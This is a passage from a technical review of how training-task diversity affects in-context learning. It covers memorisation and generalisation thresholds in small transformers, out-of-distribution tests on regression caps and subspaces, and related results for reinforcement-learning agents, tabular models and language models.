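Suppose the sequence from chain B ends in state 3. From that state, chain A moves to state 7 with probability 0.5, while chain B moves to state 1 with probability 0.6. If the last MLP gets the chain's identity from the task vector and the current state from elsewhere, it should now give state 7 a probability of about 0.5.

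The trained networks' forecasts closely matched those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from one sequence and took the current state from the other. The test also worked with 64 and 128 chains, where the ablations had given an incomplete picture. In networks that identify chains by state frequencies, swapping the output of the first attention layer had a similar effect.

Patching is stronger evidence than an attention pattern because the researchers changed the task vector and the forecast changed accordingly. Patching shows where the network stores information about the chain, but not how that information is represented.

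### The lower threshold

The lower threshold, M₁, is the pool size above which the network generalises on transitions at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at about 94 chains by checking whether the second layer's attention to matching positions ever rose above 0.45. They trained networks on 94 chains from 64 different sets of starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

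They explain the split as a race between two circuits whose forecasts the network mixes:

forecast = θ · (forecast of circuit a) + (1 − θ) · (forecast of circuit b).

Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and a circuit with a low weight also learns more slowly. If circuit a has a weight of 0.9, its training signal is multiplied by 0.9, while circuit b's is multiplied by 0.1. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit dominates, even if the other would have been better in the end.

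Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs, roughly doubled the threshold, to about 190 chains. Giving the last MLP the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold, to roughly 940.

The first intervention is more convincing. It changes only the training updates, so the network can still represent the same solutions, and a threshold set by capacity alone would not have moved. The second intervention also removes the need to identify the chain from the context. This could free capacity as well as save time, so a higher threshold would fit either explanation.

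The number of weights is also evidence against a capacity limit as the explanation here. Each chain has ten rows of nine free probabilities, so 94 chains have 8,460 in total, while the network has about 91,000 weights.

### The upper threshold

Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and later memorises, as in the transient cases described earlier. Above the upper threshold, M₂, it should generalise indefinitely, though no finite training run can confirm this.

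Gibson and colleagues instead measured how long generalisation lasts at different pool sizes. They counted from when the induction head formed until the training loss fell below that of the ideal generaliser, which requires some memorisation. Fitting the 1/(M₂ − M)² curve given earlier to these durations gives a threshold of about 7,000 chains.

A second estimate uses the share of chains that a network memorises. The researchers extrapolated this share to the end of training for each pool size, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line as the pool grew beyond about 256 chains. The line reaches zero when extended to a pool of about 5,000 chains. This estimate involves two extrapolations, one in training time and one in pool size.

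The two figures agree on the order of magnitude, but neither shows that the threshold exists. Far below 7,000 chains, the fitted curve looks much like one that never diverges. Between 1,000 and 2,000 chains, it rises by a factor of (6,000/5,000)² = 1.44, as would a duration that grew as M^0.53. The two curves separate only near the threshold. Between 5,000 and 6,500 chains, the fitted curve rises 16-fold and the power law rises by about 15%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the largest pools, where training takes longest.

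### Evidence that capacity sets the upper threshold

To find out what could limit memorisation, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network with only the task recognition head. It receives pairs of states directly, averages their codes and decodes the average, so it cannot form an induction head. They looked for the pool size at which this network could no longer get a lower training loss than the ideal generaliser.

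This pool size grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, for vectors with fewer than 100 entries. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the pool size by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector back into the right transition probabilities, much more than telling the chains apart.

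Gibson and colleagues call limited capacity the likely cause of the upper threshold in the full transformer. This is plausible because 7,000 chains have 630,000 free probabilities, about seven for every weight. But they varied capacity in the smaller network and inferred the full transformer's threshold by extrapolation, so the evidence that capacity causes the upper threshold is weaker than the evidence that speed causes the lower one.

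### How far this settles the dispute

For this transformer and these chains, speed appears to determine whether the network ever generalises, and capacity probably determines whether it keeps generalising. Short training runs will mostly show the limit set by speed, while very long runs may show the limit set by capacity.

It is less clear how the regression results fit in. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues marks where further training brings the network closer to ridge regression instead of dMMSE, so it resembles the upper threshold more than the lower one. Lack of storage is unlikely to explain it, because 2¹⁴ regression vectors amount to only 131,072 numbers and the base network has roughly 1.6 million weights, but decoding could still be the bottleneck. Slowing one circuit at a time, as Gibson and colleagues did, could test whether speed matters in regression too. The transition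 at one task per dimension has a different cause, because linear attention cannot express the memorising predictor.

### A task vector does not prove memorisation

A network with a task recognition head and no induction head can still generalise. In the smaller network of Gibson and colleagues, a task vector with about 100 entries or more can hold the whole ten-by-ten transition table. When a network with a task vector this large trained on enough chains, its error on new chains approached that of the ideal generaliser, although it had no induction head. Its decoder read transition frequencies from the task vector instead of looking up a stored chain.

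The full transformer can do this as well. When the researchers forced its second layer to spread attention evenly, which rules out an induction head, a network of width about 100 still went through all four phases, including generalisation on transitions. With few chains, however, the smaller network memorised them even when its task vector could have held the full table, so sufficient room did not guarantee generalisation.

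Swapping task vectors between two training chains cannot show whether a network has memorised the pool or learned the whole task family, because the forecast would follow the swapped vector whether it encoded a stored chain's identity or its transition frequencies. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from the task vectors of their memorising networks. For comparison, they built vectors to encode one kind of information and tested how well the other could be read from them. When the pool was small enough for the network's width, the decoders identified the chain better from the task vectors than from vectors built to encode transition frequencies. They never recovered transition frequencies better from the task vectors than from vectors built to encode identity. These networks had apparently stored which chain was likely, as a memoriser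 would.

A more direct test is to take the task vector from a held-out chain's sequence and patch it into a sequence from a training chain. If the forecasts then follow the held-out chain's transitions, the decoder can use a transition table it has never stored. If they follow one training chain or a mixture of several, the network is retrieving from its stored pool.

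## Testing tasks from outside the training family

A network that solves held-out tasks has learned more than its pool, but it may still fail on tasks from outside the family. Even the ideal generaliser uses the family's distribution as its prior. Suppose every regression vector in a family points roughly north. The ideal generaliser's predictions then favour vectors that also point roughly north, and it passes every test that uses tasks from that family. Researchers have to draw tasks from a different distribution to find out whether a network can learn a vector that points south.

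Training tasks can be diverse in their number and in how much of the space of possible tasks they cover. A million vectors drawn from a narrow cone cover less of the space than a hundred drawn from all directions. The sweeps described earlier varied only the number of tasks.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues varied how much of the task family the training tasks covered. Their tasks are regression vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, so each task is a point on a sphere. They trained only on vectors within an angle φ of a chosen direction. These vectors form a cap, which is half the sphere when φ is 90° and the whole sphere when φ is 180°. They trained 12 transformers, one for each multiple of 15° from 15° to 180°, and drew a new vector for every training sequence, so pool size did not limit any of these networks.

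They then tested each network on 5°-wide bands of the sphere at increasing distances from the pole. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors from their own cap but badly outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even directly opposite the pole, where there were no training tasks. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

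A 120° cap leaves out less of the sphere than one might expect. The table gives the share of the sphere that lies inside a cap:

| Half-angle φ | In 3 dimensions | In 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

The transition came at about 120° in both ten and three dimensions, although at that angle a network has trained on 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions and only 75% in three. In ten dimensions, the remaining 6% still includes vectors 60° from the nearest training vector. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of the sphere the network has to extend its solution to. Networks with two, three and ten layers also all changed at about the same angle. The pool-size threshold, by contrast, rose with dimension and, in small networks, with depth.

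The researchers found similar transitions in other problems. The transition came at about 135° in a classification task, and at 60° or 135° for small nonlinear functions, depending on how they sampled the functions' parameters. When they restricted the inputs, rather than the regression vectors, to a cap, the transition was much noisier and came near 105°.

### What a narrow prior gains and loses

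Networks trained on narrow caps had learned something useful about their family. With only a few examples, they predicted tasks from their own cap better than *ordinary least squares*, which is ridge regression without a penalty and favours no direction. In long contexts, however, least squares was more accurate than the network trained on the 15° cap. Networks trained on caps wider than 120° performed much like least squares, except that their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten noise-free examples, which are enough to determine the answer.

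The ideal Bayesian predictor for a cap does badly on tasks outside it. It gives no probability to vectors beyond the edge, so at best it chooses the nearest vector inside. For a 90° cap and a task 175° from the pole, the nearest vector is 85° away, which adds 2 − 2cos 85°, or about 1.8, to the squared error. Always answering zero would add only 1. The transformers beat this predictor outside the cap, and those trained on caps of 45° or more already generalised beyond it to some extent. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the networks succeeded there because they had not fully fitted the Bayesian solution. Similarly, networks trained on large pools solved held-out tasks because they had not fitted the memorising predictor.

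### Coverage and pool size together

To combine the two kinds of diversity, the researchers trained 480 networks: four for each combination of 12 cap angles and ten pool sizes from 4 to 2,048. They measured errors near the pole, which is always inside the family, and 175° away from it. After scaling the errors by the largest possible value, they counted anything below 0.01 as good. The networks fell into three groups:

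| Training tasks | New tasks near the pole | Tasks opposite the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Poor | Poor |
| Many tasks, narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many tasks, wide cap | Good | Good |

A held-out test with tasks from the same family can distinguish the first row from the other two, but not the second from the third. The boundary for tasks opposite the pole ran diagonally across the map, so the coverage a network needs depends on the size of its pool. With few tasks, a wide cap worsened performance even inside the family, probably because the same number of vectors had to cover a larger area.

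The exact boundaries depend on the 0.01 cut-off and on the length of training. Each network trained on about 7.4 million sequences, far fewer than in the regression sweep of Raventós and colleagues. The researchers report that the networks had converged, but some of the runs described earlier changed long after they seemed to have settled.

### Measuring the alignment of two task distributions

A cap either contains a task or does not. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* gives a finer measure for a linear attention layer. Training tasks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C_train, and test tasks follow one with covariance C_test. These matrices describe how strongly the tasks vary in each direction. The expected error on test tasks is the sum of two terms. One depends on the test tasks only through their average variance, and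 the other is the *misalignment error*,

e_misalign = tr(C_test K)/d,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and d is the dimension. When there are more than d² training sequences,

K = q(R + zI)⁻¹ + z²(R + zI)⁻², with z = (ρ + c)/α.

Here R is the average of wwᵀ over the pool, q is a number that depends on the training error, ρ is the noise variance, c is the average variance of a task's entries, and α is the number of examples per dimension. K is largest in the directions where the pool varies least, so test tasks that point in those directions add the most to the error.

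A simpler measure, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d, follows the same idea but ignores the limits of a finite pool and context. For a small example, suppose tasks have two dimensions, with a variance of 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other during training. With unlimited training tasks, ten examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the best linear attention layer multiplies its raw estimate by 0.81 in the strong direction and by 0.60 in the weak one. The four test distributions below have the same total variance:

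| Test tasks | Variances | Simple measure | Error above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction only | 2 and 0 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Same as training | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Variances swapped | 0.4 and 1.6 | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| Weak direction only | 0 and 2 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

The layer does better on tasks in the strong direction than on tasks from its own training distribution. Lower error on shifted tasks can therefore mean those tasks are easier for this layer, so a fair comparison needs a reference predictor.

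The theory also predicts that a larger pool can increase error on some tasks. In simulations with 120 dimensions, as the pool grew, error fell steadily on tasks from the training distribution but rose for some poorly aligned directions. Testing different pool sizes only on tasks from the same family would miss this increase.

The measure also worked for a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs. Across a range of test distributions, the full measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the network's error, and the simple one had 0.96. In all these tests, however, the training and test tasks varied along the same axes and differed only in how much they varied along each.

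The best training distribution is not always the test distribution. When the pool is small, according to the theory, it is better to train on tasks that vary more strongly in the main directions of the test tasks, because a layer trained on few tasks learns either a few directions well or many directions poorly. This advantage shrinks as the pool grows.

### New combinations of familiar directions

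If training tasks never vary in some direction, C_train has no inverse and the simple measure can't be used. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Their training vectors come from several low-dimensional subspaces. For instance, each vector may lie in one of two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, with no vector having components in both.

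They prove that the best linear attention layer can still learn any such combination if the contexts are long enough. As with small pools, this is because a linear layer that recovers its training vectors in long contexts also recovers their sums. For example, if every training vector lies on the horizontal or vertical axis, the layer still recovers (0.7, 0.7), although no training vector was near it.

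An ideal Bayesian predictor for the same family would usually fail here. Its prior places every task on one of the axes, so with a long context its estimate would move towards (0.7, 0) or (0, 0.7) and miss half of the signal. As with the caps, the predictor that matches the family less closely does better on tasks outside it.

The result changes for directions that training never used. If a test subspace is tilted out of the span of the training tasks by an angle θ, the layer's error in long contexts is

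q·sin²θ + σ²,

where q is now the number of dimensions that the training tasks span and σ² is the noise variance. As with a pool of too few tasks, the layer loses the part of the vector outside the span. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°, where the layer does no better than always answering zero.

A six-layer transformer behaved the same way. Kwon and colleagues trained it on two five-dimensional subspaces, and with long contexts it learned combinations of the two almost perfectly. Its error outside their span approached the value given by the formula. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions. A transformer trained on multiples of three cosine functions, one function at a time, could learn mixtures of all three. One trained on a single cosine did worse as the test function moved away from that cosine.

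They suggest that this explains earlier reports of success outside the training distribution. They repeated one of these experiments, in which the training tasks varied equally in all five dimensions and the test tasks varied by different amounts along rotated axes. Training had therefore already covered every direction in the new test distribution.

This explanation does not cover the narrow caps. The vectors in even the 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet the network trained on that cap failed outside it. Weak variation in most of those directions could partly explain this, but not the failure opposite the pole. A vector 175° from the pole is the reverse of one 5° from it. The linear attention layer in Kwon and colleagues' analysis makes equally large errors on a vector and its reverse, and a covariance matrix does not distinguish them either. The softmax transformers must therefore have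 learned which way the vectors point, which neither theory includes.

### Choosing a fair reference predictor

Ridge regression with the training penalty stops being optimal when the variance of the tasks or of the noise changes, so a network's distance from it no longer equals the network's excess error. Every test outside the family needs two reference predictors, one that is optimal for the new distribution and one that is optimal for the training family. A network that matches the second has learned the training family but has not adapted to the shift.

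*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) also compares a pretrained transformer with predictors that know the test distribution. It proves that for moderate shifts, no such predictor can improve faster than the transformer as examples accumulate. The paper measures shift by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if the test distribution includes tasks that the training distribution could never produce. The guarantee therefore covers changes in how common the training tasks are, but not tasks from outside a cap.

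After a network passes the same-family test, four further tests form a series of increasing difficulty:

| Test | Tasks to draw | Reference that knows the shift | Reference tied to the training family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Combinations of tasks from separate training regions | Ridge with a prior over the whole span of those regions | Bayesian predictor for the separate regions |
| Scale or noise | Longer or shorter vectors, or noisier answers | Ridge with the penalty for the new variances | Ridge with the training penalty |
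| Unseen directions | Vectors partly or wholly outside the training span | Ridge with a prior that includes the new directions | Best predictor limited to the training span |
| Another function class | For example, quadratic functions after linear ones | Best predictor for the new class | Best fit from the training class |

Each test should change only one thing. A graded shift, such as tilts of 15°, 30° and 45°, is more informative than a single extreme one. A useful control is a network of the same design trained on the shifted tasks. If it also fails, the tasks may be too hard for that network.

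#### Interpolation

The regression sweep tests tasks on paths between two pool vectors. If the vectors along a path keep a typical length, these tasks stay within the same normal family, so ridge regression with the training prior remains a fair reference. The test goes beyond the family only if the training distribution has a gap, as it does with two separate subspaces. Success then shows that a network can combine what it has learned, which is a weaker ability than learning a new direction.

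#### Shifted scale or noise

The ideal ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the task variance. Suppose a family of single slopes has a task variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and the noise variance rises to 4 at test time. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated slope when every input is 1:

| Predictor | 4 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge with the training penalty, 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.062 |
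| Ridge with the new penalty, 4 | 0.50 | 0.059 |

The two references are far apart with four examples, so a network's error shows which one it resembles, but they nearly coincide with 64. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) likewise finds that shifts in noise and tasks matter less as the context grows. Researchers should therefore run this test with short contexts as well as long ones.

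Another check, which needs no new reference, is to multiply every answer in the context by three. This triples the predictions of ridge regression and least squares, so a network that has learned either procedure should triple its prediction too. Networks may fail such tests even when they do well on their own family. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems performed poorly on answers from an unfamiliar distribution, while gradient descent did not. Goddard and colleagues, however, found that networks trained on caps of at least 45° also solved tasks with vectors of length less than 1.

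#### Unseen directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, restricted the inputs x to ten of 20 dimensions during training and tested transformers on inputs from the other ten. The transformers failed, while least squares worked as well as before. The paper reports very similar results when the regression vectors were restricted instead. That second experiment isolates the effect of new tasks better because the inputs keep their usual distribution. With unfamiliar inputs, a network may also fail because the weights applied to the new directions received hardly any training.

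The result is good evidence that these transformers did not run a general least-squares procedure, which would work in every direction. It doesn't show that they failed to learn the family they were trained on. Hill and colleagues also point out that least squares had a much lower error than the transformers on familiar directions once there were enough examples, but the data had no noise, so least squares could reach almost zero error.

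They found a sign of the shift inside the network. For familiar sequences, the vectors in the last layer varied mainly along the same two directions. A test based on these directions accepted 94% of familiar sequences but only 19% of sequences from the unseen subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the test accepted more than 90% of both. Researchers could use such a test to detect that a sequence is unfamiliar to the network before they know the correct answers.

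#### Another function class

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, and tested each one on all three. Given enough examples from an unfamiliar class, each transformer performed about as well as a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions behaved like a straight line fitted to curved data. Training on more tasks from the same class did not improve performance on unfamiliar classes.

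The best fit within the training class is an especially useful reference here. For y = x² with inputs spread evenly around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, because the contributions of positive and negative inputs cancel out. As the context grows, the predictions of a network limited to linear functions should therefore approach zero, while those of a network that can learn the new class should approach x².

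Success with unfamiliar labels is weaker evidence that a network can learn a new class of functions. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network had to compute a linear function and then copy the label of an example with a similar value. After training on a wide range of labels, it could handle labels it had never seen. But it failed when the function was quadratic instead of linear, even though the right label was usually in the context.

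## Applying the test to reinforcement-learning agents, tabular models and language models

In regression, researchers can draw unlimited new tasks and calculate how an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser would answer. They can rarely do both with larger systems. A program may generate new levels for a game-playing agent on demand, but there is usually no formula for the best way to learn them. For a language model, nobody can write down the distribution its tasks come from.

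Researchers can still compare scores on seen and held-out tasks, but they replace the ideal predictors with a weak reference, such as random play, and a strong one, such as a planner that knows the rules of each task. The evidence is weaker than in regression because these references show how well a system does on new tasks, but not whether its mistakes are those of a memoriser.

### Game levels as tasks

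In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. If a program generates game levels, each level is a task, the program defines the task family, and a fixed set of levels is the training pool.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of 16 procedurally generated games called Procgen. They trained agents on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on held-out levels. In almost all the games, agents trained on small pools did much worse on new levels than on the levels they had trained on. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

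In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the pool passed a certain size. The regression transformers instead became less accurate on seen tasks as the pool grew. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large pool works as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easier levels that it needs for harder ones. An agent has to discover a solution before it can memorise it, so generalising across the pool can improve its score on the training levels.

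A further experiment shows how misleading training scores can be. The agents always played the levels in the same order and had to complete each one to reach the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

Procgen mostly tests zero-shot generalisation. Its games need little memory, so a good score on new levels shows that a fixed policy works there from the start, but gives little evidence about whether the agent learns from context.

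Levels can also be new in different ways. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated three of these ways in Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. They varied the number of maps, object assignments or recipe structures, then switched the agent to new ones of the same kind. More variety of any kind reduced the drop in success at the switch. In a second environment, the drop was about 0.95 with one object assignment and still about 0.5 with 1,000.

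A new recipe structure is the hardest test because, unlike a new map or set of objects, it changes the order of steps the agent has to find. A held-out score therefore means little unless researchers report which parts of the task were new.

These agents also kept updating their weights after the switch. Over a series of ten task distributions, a little variety helped them learn the later distributions, but a lot of variety made their success on new tasks level off, and a test with frozen weights would not detect this levelling off.

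### An open-ended task space

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, tests learning from context more directly. Its agent, AdA, makes several attempts at the same task in a 3D world. The agent's weights stay fixed during the test, but its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. Some tasks hide the rules for combining objects, so the agent has to experiment.

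The generator can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, each of which pairs a world with a game. The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the training distribution, after checking that none was in the pool. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of these tasks.

The team had no formula for ideal play, so they divided AdA's reward by that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. This is a demanding reference for a first attempt, because the copy has already practised the tasks, whereas even an ideal learner would need time to find out the hidden rules. A low score on the first attempt may therefore reflect missing information, much as ridge regression makes large errors before it has seen any examples. The copy is also a trained network, so it may fall short of the best possible play.

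To study pool size, the team compared two pools:

| Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the larger pool did better on the test tasks, especially at the 20th percentile of scores, and the larger of two networks gained more. The paper takes this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting small pools. Large networks may instead make better use of extra variety. Scores on the training tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

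The nominal pool sizes are also hard to compare with those in regression. AdA's main single-agent run used the pool of 25 billion tasks and lasted 100 billion steps. An attempt takes at least 75 steps, so the agent can have trained on at most 1.3 billion tasks, about 5% of the pool, and its supply of tasks was practically unlimited. A curriculum also favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Finally, two pool sizes with one random seed each are too few to locate a threshold.

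The team also wrote 30 single-agent tasks by hand. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which human players could do but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in the generator's output, so this task was close to the edge of the family.

### Varying the number of decision problems

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to the regression sweep. The tasks are *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The task generator, AnyMDP, draws these rules at random but makes valuable states hard to reach by chance. In the pool-size experiment, each task has 16 states and five actions.

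The rules of every simulated task are known, so the researchers could compute an optimal policy for each one. They trained a network, OmniRL, to predict the optimal action at every step from the states, actions and rewards so far. They used four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 tasks respectively.

They measured learning from context by how far the loss falls along a sequence,

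d_t = 1 − L_t/L_0,

where L_0 is the loss at the start and L_t the loss after t steps. A value of 80% means that the context has removed four fifths of the initial loss.

| Training tasks | Best d_t, seen tasks | Best d_t, held-out tasks | Training iteration with best held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 72,000 |
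| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 80,000 or later |

The seen-task figures for the two smallest pools are lower limits because the researchers stopped training once results on held-out tasks began to deteriorate.

The network trained on 100 tasks used its context mainly to identify a familiar task. It reached a d_t of 80% on seen tasks after about 880 steps, compared with 5,200 for the network trained on 128,000 tasks. As in the Markov-chain experiments, recognising a stored task takes less data than learning a new one. Wang and colleagues recommend judging agents at the end of a long context, because a short test can favour a memoriser if the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

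Generalisation was also transient. With pools of up to 10,000 tasks, further training made the networks worse on held-out tasks while they kept improving on seen ones. The best held-out result took 36 times as long to reach with 10,000 tasks as with 100, or growth of roughly M^0.78. The early-stopping time in regression grew as M^0.47. With only three points and a different learning-rate schedule, the difference between the exponents may not be meaningful.

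The network trained on 128,000 tasks had its best held-out result at the end of training, after 80,000 iterations. But the network trained on 10,000 tasks had peaked at 72,000 iterations, so the run was too short to show that the larger pool's held-out performance would last.

The design also differs from the regression sweep by using a fixed set of training sequences. The smallest pool has 1,280 sequences per task and the largest has one. If the networks trained on the same sequences several times, they could have memorised sequences as well as tasks. But all four training sets were the same size, so repetition alone would not explain why only the smaller pools led to poor results on new tasks.

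A stronger test is possible here because a researcher can compute the memorising predictor by averaging the stored problems' optimal policies, weighting each policy by how well its problem fits the context. The researcher would have to use a reference network trained on fresh tasks in place of the generalising predictor.

The choice of generator matters as well as the number of tasks. In a larger experiment, OmniRL was trained on AnyMDP problems with 16 to 128 states. On new 64-state AnyMDP problems, it reached 91% of the way from random to optimal play. A version trained on problems from Garnet, an older generator, reached only 47% on the same test, although it scored 87% on new 64-state problems from Garnet itself. On a simulated pendulum, which came from neither generator, the AnyMDP version scored between 73% and 92%, depending on the strength of gravity, and the Garnet version scored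 zero. A model can therefore do well on new problems from its own generator and still fail completely on a problem that people care about.

Training pools are much smaller where no task generator exists. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 tasks, including simulated robot control, and reports that the agent could not yet handle significantly new tasks. It performed at random level on a task that involved picking an object from a bin, and below random level on a task with a kettle.

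### Tabular models trained on synthetic data

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts missing values in tables. Each dataset is a task. The rows with known answers form the context, the remaining rows are the queries, and the network predicts the missing answers without changing its weights.

Its developers trained it on synthetic datasets. A generator draws a random rule that links the columns, such as a network of causes and effects, then uses the rule to produce the rows. The generator keeps drawing new rules throughout training, so there is no fixed pool of tasks to memorise, and comparing seen with held-out tasks reveals little.

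Whether the synthetic family resembles real data remains an open question. Even the ideal predictor for the generator can be badly wrong about data the generator rarely produces.

Suppose a generator draws slopes with variance 0.01 and noise with variance 0.25. The ideal ridge penalty for this family is 0.25/0.01 = 25. If a real dataset has a slope of 1 and every input is 1, the expected slope estimate after n rows is n/(n + 25), which is 0.29 after 10 rows and 0.98 after 1,000. In this example, the mismatch between the generator and the real data does the most harm in small tables, where users also rely most on the prior. If the generator never produced curved relationships and the real relationship is curved, more rows might not help.

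A useful check is to compare the network with a model fitted only to the real dataset, on tables of several sizes. If the network does worse on small tables but catches up on larger ones, its prior probably fits the data poorly. If it falls further behind as tables grow, the rule behind the data may lie outside the synthetic family, or the network may be unable to use long contexts. Testing it on generated tables of the same length would help distinguish these two explanations.

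If developers adjust the generator until the network does well on a benchmark, the benchmark's datasets have become validation tasks, even though the network never trained on them.

A model can also succeed on data from a different source than its training tasks. *ICR-RL* (2025) turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem and gives it to a general-purpose model such as TabPFN, which has never trained on an agent's experience. This tests transfer beyond the synthetic family the model was trained on, so a failure would not show that the model had not learned that family.

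### Language models have no defined task family

A language model's training text includes many tasks, such as translation, arithmetic and argument, but there is no sampler that could draw a new task from the same distribution. It is also unclear how to count the tasks, since translating French into English and French into German could be one task or two. Outside researchers usually have no list of what a commercial model was trained on.

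Researchers therefore hold out whole categories of tasks or whole training environments. An environment is a program that generates problems and checks the answers, such as one that produces Sudoku puzzles. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments with different rules. New puzzles from a Sudoku program used in training test generalisation within one environment. If we treat the environment as the task, these puzzles are like new sequences from a task seen in training.

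In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training environments directly. They wrote 400 environments by hand, including sorting, integration, logic puzzles and problems from programming contests. They set aside 50 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each, for a test of 2,500 problems. They built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

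They trained four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on each set of environments, using the same set-up. The problems in each environment got harder once the model reached 90% accuracy at the current level. For all four models, more training environments led to higher accuracy on the held-out ones. A single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the amount of data alone does not explain the improvement.

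The comparison has limits. The held-out environments come from the same team's collection, so the task family is roughly the reasoning problems that these researchers chose to write. The nested sets come from a single selection, and a different first environment might have given a different starting point. With only 50 test environments, some sampling error also remains.

Overlap with pretraining text is a more basic problem. That text probably included solved Sudoku puzzles, sorting methods and discussions of contest problems, so an environment can be new in reinforcement learning but already covered in pretraining. Training on other environments may teach the model a new general skill, or it may make the model better at using what it learned in pretraining.

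Comparing scores from before and after the extra training shows how much accuracy changed, but not which of these explanations is right. Testing the model on newly invented rules would give better evidence, particularly if researchers wrote the rules after collecting the pretraining text. Familiar puzzles with new names would give weaker evidence, since the model could still recognise the structure.

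*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for agents that use software tools. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score across four benchmark domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains beyond 500 environments. About half of the gain came from one web-search benchmark, where accuracy rose from 7% to 47%. The test used public benchmarks instead of new draws from the environment generator, so it doesn't separate the effect of pool size from the effect of how closely the training environments resemble those benchmarks.

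Both studies measure success after the weights have changed, so neither isolates learning from context. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a closer equivalent of the regression test. The model plays several episodes under the same hidden rules, with its weights fixed and the transcript of earlier episodes in its context. If performance improves across episodes in held-out environments, the model is learning from the earlier episodes.

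### New combinations of familiar facts

Prompts to language models often put familiar facts into unfamiliar wording. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, study this with four-layer transformers and artificial text. They insert 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, into sequences from ten templates. The templates can differ in the Markov chain that generates the surrounding symbols, in the positions of the fact, or in both. Training includes every fact and every template, and the test uses combinations of fact and template that were left out of training.

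When each fact appeared in only one template, the networks recalled it almost perfectly in that template. If the fact's position varied between templates, they failed to recall it in new templates, and more training did not help. When the position was the same in all templates, low diversity only delayed recall in new templates. The networks saw each fact about equally often in every condition, so the failure came from pairing each fact with too few templates.

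Networks also took longer to learn from more varied data. After 3,000 training steps, networks that had seen each fact in an intermediate number of templates recalled facts best in new pairings, but by 16,000 steps those that had seen more templates had overtaken them. The networks trained on the most varied data had at first failed on familiar pairings too, so their early failures were a sign of unfinished training rather than memorisation.

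This tests recall from the weights, not learning a new task from context. It shows why a language-model benchmark should specify what it holds out. A model may have stored a fact and still fail on a new pairing of fact and template, and success on new pairings does not show that it has learned anything about facts or templates absent from its training data.

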